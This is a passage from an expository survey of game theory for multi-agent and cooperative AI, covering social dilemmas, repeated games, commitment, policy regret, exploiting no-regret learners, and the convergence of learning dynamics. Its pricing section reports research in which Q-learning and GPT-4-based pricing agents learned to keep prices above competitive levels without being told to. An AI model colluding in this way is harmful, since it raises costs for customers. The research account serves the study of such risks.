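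A player would defect whether they treated the other player as nature or as an enemy. Defecting would be correct in both cases, because it is the best response to anything the other player does. The poor result therefore doesn't come from misjudging the other player, and predicting the other's action better wouldn't improve it.

### Nearly the same aims, and the worst outcome

Conitzer and Oesterheld use a game called the Traveler's Dilemma to show that the loss need not shrink as the players' interests come closer together. Two AI agents each provide one part of a service and choose its quality, a whole number from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part, so its overall quality q is the lower of the two numbers. Each agent's payoff is q, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower quality, or 2 if both chose the same.

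If both choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that goes down to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10 and leaves the other with 6. If the other also goes down to 6, both get 8. An agent that then goes down to 5 gets 9. From any matching pair above 0, undercutting by one step lowers q by 1 but raises the bonus by 2. The only equilibrium is 0 for both, where each gets 2 and the quality is as bad as possible. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that typical learning methods that use only an agent's own payoff, such as Q-learning with random exploration, would converge to this equilibrium.

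Without the bonus, the agents would be allies, and any matching pair of qualities would be an equilibrium, including 7 for both. Even a small bonus changes this. Suppose agents can choose qualities in steps of 0.01, and the bonus is 0.04 for the lower choice and 0.02 for a tie. Each agent's payoff is then always within 0.04 of the service's quality, but an agent who undercuts a tie by one step still gains 0.02 in bonus and loses only 0.01 in quality. The agents still end up choosing 0 and get 0.02 each, instead of the 7.02 each would get if both chose 7.

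In a 2023 talk, also called *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer concluded from this game that aligning individual AI systems is not enough. The calculation supports him for agents that choose once, separately, and each for its own payoff. It also shows why you can't predict the outcome from how similar two payoff functions are. The two agents get almost the same payoff as each other in every cell, but their best responses depend on small differences in payoff between neighbouring cells.

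### What repetition can repair

Players who meet again can punish each other. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a strategy for the Prisoner's Dilemma called grim trigger, which cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever. Suppose both players use it, with a discount factor of γ. Cooperating in every round is worth

3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3 / (1 − γ).

A player who defects gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 + γ / (1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good if γ is 1/3 or more. With γ = 0.5, cooperating is worth 6 and defecting is worth 5. With γ = 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting is worth 4.25. The threat is credible because once both players have started to defect, neither gains by being the only one to cooperate again.

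The same approach works in the other games. In the Up and Down game, if γ is at least 1/2, the row player will keep to Up when the column player threatens to play Left forever after any Down. In the Traveler's Dilemma with whole-number qualities, the threat of permanent zeros keeps both agents at 7 if γ is at least 1/8, because an agent that undercuts gains 1 once and then loses 7 in every later round.

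Game theorists have a group of results about this, known as the folk theorem. They apply to any combination of average payoffs that the players could reach by some pattern of play and that gives each player more than the others could hold her down to. If the players are patient enough, some equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game yields those payoffs. In a zero-sum game this adds nothing, because if one player gets more than the game's value to her, the other gets less than its value to him. In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player need only get more than 1, so many combinations qualify.

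This creates a new problem, because patient players have several equilibria to choose from. They could cooperate in every round and get 3 each, or they could agree that the first player defects in every third round while the second keeps cooperating, which averages 3.33 for the first and 2 for the second. Defecting forever is still an equilibrium. The theorem shows that good outcomes are possible, but not which outcome to expect. A later section discusses how to choose.

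Repetition also fails to sustain cooperation if both players know which round is the last. Both will defect in that round whatever happened earlier, so neither can deter defection in the round before by threatening to retaliate in the last. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that some games, such as a nuclear war, happen only once.

Cooperation can be fragile even when the game continues. In a model by Moon and Conitzer, people interact on a social network, and news of a defection spreads through it. As conditions changed gradually, the largest group that could sustain cooperation dropped suddenly from everybody to nobody. Cooperation between players can also harm others. Shops that use the same kind of threat to keep prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense.

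Before a dangerous game that will be played only once, players can sometimes take turns giving up options. Conitzer and Oesterheld compare this with nuclear disarmament, in which each side wants proof of the other's last step before taking its next one. Deciding whether a series of steps can reach a good outcome is NP-hard in general. But if the players can rule out mixed strategies, a result similar to the folk theorem guarantees that they can reach cooperation. Ruling out mixed strategies may be easier for software than for people, because programmers can add code step by step that blocks certain ones.

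### Splitting a game into a shared and an opposed part

Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai proposed in 2013 to treat a two-player game as the sum of a game between allies and a game between enemies. If A is the row player's payoff and B the column player's, the shared part is (A + B) / 2 and the opposed part is (A − B) / 2. Adding the two gives A, and subtracting the second from the first gives B. In the Up and Down game this yields:

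| Outcome | Payoffs | Shared part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-Left | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Up-Right | 3, 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Down-Left | 2, 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Down-Right | 4, 0 | 2 | 2 |

The best outcome of the shared part is Up-Right, which gives each player 2.5. The opposed part is a zero-sum game worth 0.5 to the row player, because the column player can hold her to 0.5 by playing Left but can't push her lower. Kalai and Kalai add this value to the row player's share and subtract it from the column player's, so she gets 2.5 + 0.5 = 3 and he gets 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. They call this pair the coco value, short for cooperative-competitive.

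This restores much of what was lost in the mixed case. The coco value is unique, and a computer can find it in polynomial time, while no efficient method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game. In an extension to games with private information, reducing what a player knows can never raise her coco value. In the card game, for example, the players could sign a contract to name different colours and share the $6 equally, so each would get $3 whether or not anybody had looked at the card.

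But the split doesn't turn a mixed game into two easy ones, because each player has to choose a single action for both parts. The row player has to play Up to reach the best shared outcome, but in the opposed part Down is never worse for her and sometimes better. If nobody can enforce an agreement to play Up, she will play Down, he will expect it, and they will get 2 and 1 again. Kalai and Kalai intended the coco value for players who can make binding agreements.

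It also requires side payments. In the Up and Down game, the agreed outcome happens to pay 3 and 2. If Up-Right paid her 1 and him 4 instead, the coco value would still be 3 and 2, but he would have to give her 2 units after the game.

Such payments make sense only if both players measure their payoffs in the same currency. Multiplying all the column player's payoffs by 10 does not change his choices, so the equilibrium is still Down-Left. But the row player's coco value would rise from 3 to 9.3, because the calculation treats his larger numbers as money he could share with her. That assumption is reasonable for two firms that count profits in dollars, but not for two agents whose rewards are arbitrary scores that different designers chose.

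In 2013, Eric Sodomka and colleagues built the coco value into Coco-Q, a version of Q-learning for stochastic games with side payments. The idea is hard to extend beyond two players. Shiran Rachmilevitch showed in 2019 that the principles behind the two-player solution contradict each other in games with more players if one adds a mild condition about players who have no influence on the game.

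## How does the best choice change when others respond to how you play?

In the Up and Down game, the row player gets 2 in equilibrium, because the column player expects Down and picks Left. Now suppose she can commit, which means fixing her strategy first in a way that he can see and rely on. If she commits to playing Up with probability p, he gets 1 − p on average from Left and 2p from Right. Right is at least as good for him once p reaches 1/3, and she then gets

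3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − p.

Her average payoff is highest at the smallest p that keeps him on Right. At p = 1/3 she averages 11/3, or about 3.67. He is indifferent at that point, so in practice she would play Up a little more often, such as 40% of the time, which gives her an average of 3.6.

She earns this by playing Up, a dominated action. Each time she plays it, she still gets 1 less than she could have in that round. But because she plays Up consistently, he switches from Left to Right, which is worth 2 to her in every round.

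Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed a firm that sets its output before its rival does. The player who commits is the leader, and the other is the follower. The Stackelberg value is the most the leader can get when the follower plays a best response. It is never below what the leader gets in a Nash equilibrium, because she could commit to her part of that equilibrium. Finding the best commitment is easier than finding an equilibrium. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that a leader facing one follower can do it by solving one linear program for each of his actions. Each program finds her best mix among those that make him choose that action, and she then picks the best of the results.

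The follower may do worse than he would without the commitment. At p = 1/3 the column player averages 0.67, only his security level, while in equilibrium he gets 1. If the row player committed to Up every time, he would get 2 and she would get 3.

An agent gains nothing by committing to a policy in an MDP, because nature does not respond to the policy. Commitment also gains nothing in a zero-sum game, by the minimax theorem. With an ally, cheap talk (messages that bind no one) is enough. The row player in the Up and Down game needs something that does bind her, such as a contract, a published program that plays for her, or a long record of past play.

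It also matters who gets to lead. In Chicken, each driver would like to be the one who commits to going straight.

### Learning and teaching

A long record of play can replace a formal commitment if the other player learns from it. Shoham and colleagues used the Up and Down game to argue that learning cannot be separated from teaching when several agents adapt to each other. In that game, a row player who keeps playing Up teaches the column player to play Right.

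Suppose he expects her to play each row as often as she has in the past and picks his best response to those frequencies, a rule game theorists call fictitious play. After ten rounds of Down, she starts playing Up. He stays on Left until she has played Up in more than a third of all rounds, which takes six rounds. She gets 1 instead of 2 in each of them, so she loses 6 in total compared with playing Down. She can then repeat the pattern Up, Down, Down, which keeps him on Right and earns her 3, 4 and 4. After four rounds of this, she has made up the 6 she lost.

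A row player who only learned which row has the higher payoff against the column player's current behaviour would not discover this, because Down's payoff is 1 higher than Up's before, during and after the lesson. Shoham and colleagues concluded that there is no prior reason to expect methods that worked for single agents to work with several.

### How regret can rank policies backwards

External regret has the same blind spot, because it holds the other side's moves fixed. De Farias and Megiddo (2003), in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, illustrated the problem with tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. With the payoffs from the last section, 100 rounds against tit for tat go as follows:

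| Policy | Tit for tat's moves | Total payoff | Best fixed action against those moves | External regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Cooperates once, then defects 99 times | 103 | Defect, 103 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | Cooperates 100 times | 300 | Defect, 400 | 100 |

Cooperating earns almost three times as much as defecting but has higher regret. Its regret is 100 because it is compared with a total of 400, which no player could earn, since tit for tat would not have kept cooperating with a player who defected. An algorithm that keeps external regret low, such as Hedge, will therefore learn to defect against an opponent who was willing to cooperate throughout.

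De Farias and Megiddo proposed an algorithm that chooses among a set of strategies and avoids this mistake in two ways. It follows each strategy for several rounds before judging it, and for more rounds each time it returns to that strategy. It also counts only the payoffs it received, and ignores what other strategies would have earned against the same moves.

The length of a trial matters against tit for tat because the opponent responds to a change in your play only from the second round. Defecting after a spell of cooperation earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round, while cooperating after a spell of defection earns 0 and then 3 in each later round. Defection therefore earns more in a one-round trial, but over ten rounds it earns 4 + 9 × 1 = 13, while cooperation earns 0 + 9 × 3 = 27.

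Their algorithm eventually does as well as the best available strategy if the opponent is "flexible", meaning that the average payoff from following a strategy for long enough does not depend on what happened before. Tit for tat is flexible because it forgives a defection as soon as the other player cooperates again, but grim trigger is not, because it never forgives.

### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, turned the objection into a new measure. Let uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the learner's payoff in round t, which can depend on everything she has done so far because the other side may have reacted to it. Her policy regret is

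max over a of Σ uₜ(a, …, a) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ).

The first sum is what she would have earned by playing action a in every round, with the other side reacting to that. In the tit-for-tat example, always defecting has a policy regret of 300 − 103 = 197, and always cooperating has none. The formula compares her earnings only with what she would earn by repeating a single action. A wider comparison would include cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last, which earns 301.

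This measure ranks policies sensibly, but no learner can keep it low against every opponent. Suppose she knows that her opponent either always cooperates or plays grim trigger. She can tell which only by defecting. Over 1,000 rounds against the unconditional cooperator, she would earn 4,000 by always defecting and 3,000 by always cooperating. Against grim trigger, she would earn 3,000 by always cooperating, but at most 1,003 if she defected in the first round. So she may earn 1,000 less than she could have if she never defects, and almost 2,000 less if she defects at once. Even if she chooses at random whether and when to defect, her expected loss against one of the two opponents will be at least about 667. This loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

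Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved the general result with an even less forgiving opponent. This opponent looks only at the learner's first move and, if it was one particular action, imposes the maximum loss in every later round. Her external regret is zero because her losses after the first round are the same whatever she does.

### When the other side forgets

Learning becomes possible if the opponent reacts only to the learner's last m actions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari showed that an ordinary low-regret algorithm then needs only a simple change, which is to repeat each chosen action for a batch of τ rounds and update on the average payoff. At most the first m rounds of a batch still reflect what the learner did before it. If the original algorithm has a regret of at most R(J) after J rounds, with payoffs between 0 and 1, the batched version has a policy regret of at most

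τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer batches reduce the second term, the loss from those first m rounds, but leave fewer chances to learn. For a bandit learner, who sees only the payoff of the action she took, the best batch length gives policy regret that grows like T^(2/3), while external regret can grow like √T. Ignoring constants, policy regret after a million rounds is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for external regret. Ofer Dekel and colleagues proved in 2014 that no bandit algorithm can improve on the T^(2/3) rate in general.

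Low policy regret can even rule out low external regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which payoffs depend on the learner's previous two actions. If they were the same, repeating that action pays 1/2 and switching pays 1. If they differed, every action pays 0. Over a long game, the best plan is never to switch, which earns 1/2 per round. But with that history held fixed, switching would have paid 1 in every round, so the external regret is also 1/2 per round, and the learner can avoid it only by earning almost nothing.

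They argued that such conflicts are unlikely between self-interested players. If both players use low-regret algorithms that are also stable, such as Hedge, then both will have low policy regret too. An algorithm is stable if changing a few rounds barely affects its behaviour. However, their version of policy regret counts only the opponent's reaction to the learner's last m moves, which stability keeps small. It leaves out what the learner could achieve by teaching the opponent over hundreds of rounds. Two Hedge players in the Prisoner's Dilemma end up defecting, with both low regret and low policy regret.

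In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) measure a learner's regret by comparing her with strategies that can respond to the history of play. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two tit-for-tat players get 0.6 per round, compared with 0.2 for mutual defection, and have low regret by this measure. The researchers also prove that a learner can't keep this regret low if either the opponent or the comparison strategy remembers the past perfectly.

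An opponent who remembers only the last few rounds can still react to much earlier events, because players can store information in their own actions. For example, a player who remembers only the previous round can follow grim trigger by defecting whenever either player defected in that round. After one defection, he defects in every later round because he defected in the one before. Since limiting memory isn't enough, the paper requires the influence of earlier events to fade quickly once the recent history is fixed. An opponent who looks back one round and always gives every action some minimum probability meets this condition, since he will sooner or later return to cooperation.

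Games with several states are harder still. In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) found that the learner may have to try nearly all her policies one by one, even if the opponent has a limited memory and always reacts by the same rule. With 10 states, 5 moves per game and 2 actions, she has 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10¹⁵. If the opponent also responds similarly to similar policies, she can learn something about other policies from each one she tries, and policy regret can grow as slowly as √T.

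Their framework includes commitment as a special case. When the opponent best-responds to the learner's current policy, the most she can earn is her Stackelberg value, which is what she would get by committing to her best policy in advance. Low policy regret then means that she has learned to earn close to that value.

### How to exploit a learner

The opponent may be the one running a standard learning algorithm. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved that a strategic player, the optimizer, can get nearly her Stackelberg value per round against any learner with low external regret, provided that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated (never better than some alternative and sometimes worse).

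In the Up and Down game, suppose the row player plays Up 40% of the time for 100,000 rounds, while the column player runs Hedge. Each time he plays Left, he adds 0.2 to his regret on average. His expected regret is at most 372, so he can be expected to play Left in at most about 1,860 rounds. The row player therefore averages at least 3.56 per round, even though she never announced a commitment.

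Against many common algorithms she can do better still, as long as the learner has at least three actions. Deng and colleagues call an algorithm mean-based if it nearly always picks an action whose total payoff so far is close to the highest. Hedge and Exp3 both belong to this class. Here is a version of their example, with the optimizer's payoff first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
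| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if she commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle, and she gets −2. If she commits to Bottom half the time or less, she can't average more than 0. Her Stackelberg value is therefore about 0.

Now suppose she plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. For simplicity, assume the learner always picks the action that would have earned him the highest total so far. By halfway, Left would have earned him 5, Middle −500 and Right 0, so he has been playing Left. When she switches to Bottom, Left's total falls below Right's after about five rounds. Middle's total rises by 1 per round, but it starts 500 behind Right's and only catches up at the very end. He therefore plays Right for about 495 rounds and she earns 990, or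 0.99 per round over all 1,000 rounds.

He has no external regret, because no single action played in all 1,000 rounds would have earned more than his total payoff of 0. But in nearly every round in which he played Right, Middle would have earned him 1 more. Swap regret measures this kind of loss as the amount he would have gained by replacing one of his actions with another every time he played it. His swap regret is about 495.

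An algorithm with low swap regret limits the optimizer to about her Stackelberg value. If we group the rounds by the learner's action, low swap regret means that in every sizeable group his action was close to a best response to her average play in that group, so she can't have earned much more there than by committing to that average. The same limit applies to any low-regret learner in a zero-sum game. It also applies to any low-regret learner with only two actions, because low external regret then implies low swap regret.

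The limit on the optimizer's payoff does not guarantee the learner a good outcome. In the Up and Down game he has only two actions, so she can't get more than 3.67, but when she gets that much, he gets 0.67 instead of his equilibrium payoff of 1. Low swap regret prevents her from profiting from his slow reactions, but she can still profit by committing to a strategy.

Mark Braverman and colleagues showed in 2018 that a seller can earn more from a mean-based buyer, who favors the bids that would have done best on average so far, than by repeating the best single auction. Guru Guruganesh and colleagues (2024) studied an employer who pays a learning worker well for a time, then stops paying and profits while the worker is still adjusting. This advantage can shrink if the employer doesn't know how long the relationship will last.

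Deng and colleagues left open how to compute the optimizer's best plan, which is difficult because each of her moves changes the learner's totals and therefore all his later behaviour. Later work found the problem hard in general, as the titles of *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) indicate. This difficulty gives a learner some protection against an optimal plan, but a simple plan like the one above can still be profitable.

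In zero-sum games the optimizer's gain above the value of the game cannot exceed the learner's regret, so it becomes negligible per round, though it need not be zero. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, describe a footballer who takes penalties against a goalkeeper who learns. Suppose she scores whenever he dives the wrong way, and he uses Hedge. If she alternates between left and right, then after the first kick of each pair he is slightly more likely to dive to the side she just used, and she kicks to the other side. Over 10,000 kicks she can expect about 29 more goals than the 5,000 she would get from equilibrium play.

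Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that a kicker can still manipulate a goalkeeper whose records of past kicks are unreliable. Under certain conditions, if she knows his update rule, she can score on the order of √T extra goals over T kicks, the same rate she could achieve if his records were accurate.

### Pricing algorithms

When competing shops let software set their prices, each program learns from the others' prices and influences what the others learn. If the programs all learn that a price cut starts a price war, they may keep prices high without any agreement between the shops.

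Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this with Q-learners in a simulated market. In the main experiments, two algorithms each chose among 15 prices and saw both prices from the previous round, so each had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 values to estimate. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. They typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would make compared with competing firms.

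To test whether prices were high only because the programs had failed to learn, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program responded by cutting its price too, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. This pattern resembles the threats that sustain cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

One objection is that learning took far too long, about 850,000 rounds on average, or more than 2,000 years at one price change a day. Calvano and colleagues replied that firms could train their software in simulations before using it. But software trained this way has to work with rivals it did not train with. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Nicolas Eschenbaum and colleagues found that collusion broke down when they moved trained programs to a new setting, much as Hanabi agents failed with new partners.

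Other critics questioned whether the programs had learned to collude. In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), Arnoud den Boer and colleagues examined how the algorithm works and saw no immediate reason for alarm. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that prices can stay high because the programs explore too little to discover that a lower price would be more profitable. In *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (2023), Calvano and colleagues accepted that this happens, even in markets where collusion is impossible by design, but maintained that Q-learners can also learn real strategies of reward and punishment, depending on how they explore.

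Prices also depend on the algorithm's design. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices were much lower when programs also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged. These updates are calculated as if the rival's price would have stayed the same, and external regret is calculated in the same way. This assumption leads a learner to defect against tit for tat, but it can benefit customers by lowering prices.

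Evidence from real markets is less direct. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They had to infer which stations used it from sudden changes in pricing. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had apparently adopted the software, and the rise began about a year later. That delay fits gradual learning, but the researchers could not tell from the data what the programs had learned.

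Language models can reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) let pricing agents based on models such as GPT-4 compete in a simulated market. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and harmless-looking changes to their instructions substantially changed how high prices went. The exact prices may not carry over to the newer models that have since replaced these.

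Prices can also rise without threats. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran et al., 2024) considers a firm that sets prices with a low-regret algorithm and a rival that then chooses its own prices to maximise profit. The rival can draw its prices from a fixed distribution that ignores what the first firm does, so it cannot punish a price cut. Prices still end up close to the monopoly level because the first firm's algorithm adapts to the rival's high prices. A regulator who looked only for retaliation would miss this case.

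## Can agents that learn at the same time reach an equilibrium?

If everyone else in a stochastic game keeps to a fixed policy, the remaining agent faces an ordinary MDP, and Q-learning can find her a best response. Garrido-Merchán points out that this still works if the others remember some past moves, as long as she can include their memory in the state. Against tit for tat, for example, the state only needs to include her own last move. But if the others are learning too, their policies change while she learns, and so does the MDP she faces.

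### Learning from outdated experience

In the stag hunt from the first section, each hunter gets 4 if both hunt stag, 1 for hunting stag alone and 3 for hunting hare. If one hunter's partner hunts stag 90% of the time, hunting stag gives her an average of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7, which is better than hare. If the partner, who is also learning, then drops to 50%, her average from hunting stag falls to 2.5, and she should switch to hare.

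She estimates the value of stag from her last 1,000 stag hunts, 800 of which took place before the change. Her estimate is 0.8 × 3.7 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 3.46, so she keeps hunting stag. In an MDP, old experience is as useful as new experience, but here her partner's behavior has changed, so most of her records are out of date. She could use only her last 20 hunts instead, but chance alone would typically throw that estimate off by about 0.34.

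When she finally switches to hare, her partner's records become outdated too. A changing climate would also make old data outdated, but the climate wouldn't change in response to what a hunter had learned. Games with several states add another problem, because Q-learning values an action partly by the estimated value of the next state, which depends on what the other agents will do there. Many programs also store past experience and train on it repeatedly, and they would have to correct those records for changes in the other agents' policies as well as their own.

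*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorts algorithms by how they deal with other agents whose behaviour changes as they learn. The simplest algorithms ignore the changes. Others gradually discard old data, assume that the other agent is of a known type, such as a teammate or an enemy, or learn a model of its behaviour. The most elaborate allow for the possibility that the other agent is modelling them too.

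### Why self-play goes round in circles

Agents that keep adjusting to each other might eventually reach an equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, their average strategies approach one if both agents have low regret, but the strategies they use at any given moment often don't.

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random with equal probability. Garrido-Merchán simulated fictitious play, in which each player picks a best response to the other's past frequencies. The players kept switching between heads and tails, in longer and longer runs. After 20,000 rounds, each had played heads 50.25% of the time. A player who chose heads at random with that probability would lose only 0.005 per round on average to an opponent playing a best response. But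 a player following fictitious play doesn't choose at random, so an opponent who knew the rule would win 1 every round.

Hedge, which randomises, can circle too. In rock-paper-scissors, if one player throws rock slightly too often, the other shifts towards paper, then the first shifts towards scissors, and so on. Each update follows a direction that was right for the opponent's last strategy, so the players move away from equilibrium, like somebody who walks round a circle in straight steps and ends each one slightly further from the centre. In another of Garrido-Merchán's simulations, one player started by throwing rock 40% of the time. After 2,000 updates the figure was 13.8%, and a measure of the pair's distance from equilibrium had risen from 0.036 to 1.2.

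This circling is easy to miss because the two programs' strategies circle together. Each program's results against the other look steady, while both become easier for a third player to beat. A developer who saves only the latest version of a program may therefore save a poor one. Besides averaging, one remedy is to damp the circling by penalising each program for moving away from a reference strategy, and to update that reference now and then. DeepNash, which plays Stratego, uses a method like this.

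In general-sum games, even the averages may never settle. Lloyd Shapley gave an example in 1964, which we can think of as a follower and a trendsetter who each wear red, green or blue. The follower gets 1 if their colours match. The trendsetter gets 1 if her colour comes right after his in the order red, green, blue and back to red. All other payoffs are 0. If both wear red, she moves to green, he copies her, she moves to blue, and they cycle through six colour combinations. Under fictitious play, they stay longer at each combination every time, so the share of rounds in which each has worn each colour keeps swinging.

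The only equilibrium is for both to choose colours at random, which earns each of them 1/3 on average. They do better on the cycle, where one of them always gets 1, so together they earn 1 per round instead of 2/3. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) shows that cycles like this one, where no profitable switch leads out, are stable.

### An impossibility theorem

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proved that the problem extends beyond fictitious play to all uncoupled learning rules. A rule is uncoupled if the way a player adjusts her strategy can depend on her own payoffs and on everyone's current strategies, but not on the other players' payoffs. This restriction is natural because it is much easier to see what people do than why they do it. No uncoupled rule is certain to converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game,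 even if we consider only games that have exactly one.

Without the restriction, the task would be easy. Players who knew everybody's payoffs could work out the equilibrium and move straight towards it.

One of their proofs uses a game by James Jordan in which three players each choose heads or tails. The first wants to differ from the second, the second from the third, and the third from the first. A player scores 1 for succeeding and 0 for failing. In the only equilibrium, all three choose heads or tails with equal probability. Suppose that some uncoupled rule always converges.

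1. Let the first player choose heads 52% of the time, while the other two are at 50%.
2. Now imagine a slightly different game, in which the third player gets 1.083 instead of 1 if she plays heads and the first plays tails. The probabilities 52%, 50% and 50% are the only equilibrium of this game, so a rule that always converges must leave them unchanged.
3. The first player has the same payoffs in both games. As the rule is uncoupled, it must also keep her at 52% in the original game, where that is a mistake.
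4. The same argument applies to the other two players. If one of them is slightly off while the others are at 50%, the rule doesn't correct the error.

A smooth rule returns to equilibrium after every small disturbance only if the players' corrections of their own errors add up to a pull back towards it. Here they add up to zero, so some small disturbances will grow.

This argument holds even if the players aren't clever or don't try to raise their payoffs. It applies to smooth, deterministic rules that use the players' current strategies but not their past ones. Such a rule can converge in many games, but none can converge in every game. Hart and Mas-Colell contrast this with a result by Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger. If each player knows the others' strategies and her own payoffs, and responds optimally, the players are in equilibrium. An uncoupled rule of this kind may use exactly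 the same information, but that isn't enough to guarantee that players will reach an equilibrium in every game.

### Finding an equilibrium by chance

Players can get around the theorem by using randomness and a little memory. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) describe a simple rule for games with at least one equilibrium in pure strategies. If every player repeated their previous action in the last round, and a player's own action was a best response to the others' actions, she plays it again. Otherwise she picks an action at random.

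No player can recognise an equilibrium alone, because she doesn't know whether the others are satisfied. The repetition solves this, because any dissatisfied player randomises and will sooner or later break the pattern. Once everyone is satisfied, the players have found an equilibrium and stay there forever. Players who remember only one round can't do this in general, although they can in two-player games where every action has a single best response.

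The search can be very slow. Suppose ten players have ten actions each and the game has one pure equilibrium. Players who all randomise will hit it on average once every 10 billion rounds, and they have to hit it twice in a row, so the search would take on the order of 10²⁰ rounds.

Mixed equilibria need a longer memory than pure ones. If players look back over a long enough fixed number of rounds, they can make their long-run frequencies of play approach an approximate equilibrium, but they can't guarantee that the probabilities they use in each round will also approach one. For that they need a memory they can write to, so that they can store the right mix and stop searching.

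These rules work because they let players try anything. Hart and Mas-Colell note that even the mild and sensible requirement that players never choose their currently worst action removes the guarantee of reaching equilibrium in Jordan's game. Each player in that game has only two actions, so she would always have to play the better one, and the players would cycle. The 2006 results therefore show that players can find an equilibrium without knowing each other's payoffs, but the method is closer to repeated guessing than to learning.

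### When action values are not enough

Q-learning also relies on the fact that, in an MDP, an agent that knows the correct action values can act optimally by picking the action with the highest value. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) showed that this can fail in a general-sum stochastic game, even one with two states in which the players take turns.

In their example, two players share a token. Whoever holds it decides each round whether to keep it or pass it to the other. The discount factor is 0.75. The next table gives the rewards, along with the action values in the game's only stationary equilibrium (one in which the policies don't change over time):

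| Choice | First player's reward | Second player's reward | Value to first | Value to second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First keeps | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| First passes | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Second keeps | 3 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Second passes | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The second player prefers to match the first player's choice to pass or keep the token, while the first prefers to do the opposite of the second. Both therefore have to randomise in equilibrium, with the first player passing 2/3 of the time and the second 5/12 of the time.

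If the first player's reward rises from 0 to 0.25 when she passes, and from 3 to 3.25 when the second player keeps, then in the new equilibrium the second player passes half the time instead of 5/12 of the time. But all eight action values stay the same. A program that had learned these values perfectly couldn't use them to distinguish the two games, so it couldn't work out the right policy from them.

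Each player has two options, both worth 4 to that player. The second player's mix has to make the first player indifferent between her options on her turn. That mix depends on the first player's rewards, which can't be worked out from the action values.

Repeatedly updating the values always converges in an MDP, but it can cycle in games with several players. Zinkevich and colleagues tested eight versions of this method on random two-player games with simultaneous moves. In 26% of the games with ten states and three actions per player, none of the eight settled on a stationary equilibrium. But one version found a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time, meaning that the players rotate through a fixed list of policies and nobody gains by departing from it at any stage. The players need a shared clock to use such an equilibrium.

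### Two weaker kinds of equilibrium

Learners can reach some kinds of equilibrium more reliably than a Nash equilibrium, in which players randomise independently. Robert Aumann proposed a wider concept in 1974, in which a referee draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player which action to take. The draw is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying her instruction, whatever it is.

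In Chicken, each driver gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, she gets 2 and the other gets 7. Suppose the referee picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, with equal probability. A driver who hears "swerve" knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight. Obeying earns her (6 + 2) / 2 = 4 on average and going straight earns (7 + 0) / 2 = 3.5, so she obeys. A driver who hears "straight" knows that the other will swerve, so she also obeys, because going straight earns her 7 and swerving would earn 6. Each driver averages 5, compared with 4.67 in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

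In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a player has to decide whether to follow the referee before she hears her instruction. If P is the probability distribution of the action pair (a, b), u is the first player's payoff and a′ is any alternative action, the two conditions for her are:

- Coarse correlated: the average of u(a, b) under P is at least the average of u(a′, b).
- Correlated: the same holds within the cases in which she is told to play a, for every a.

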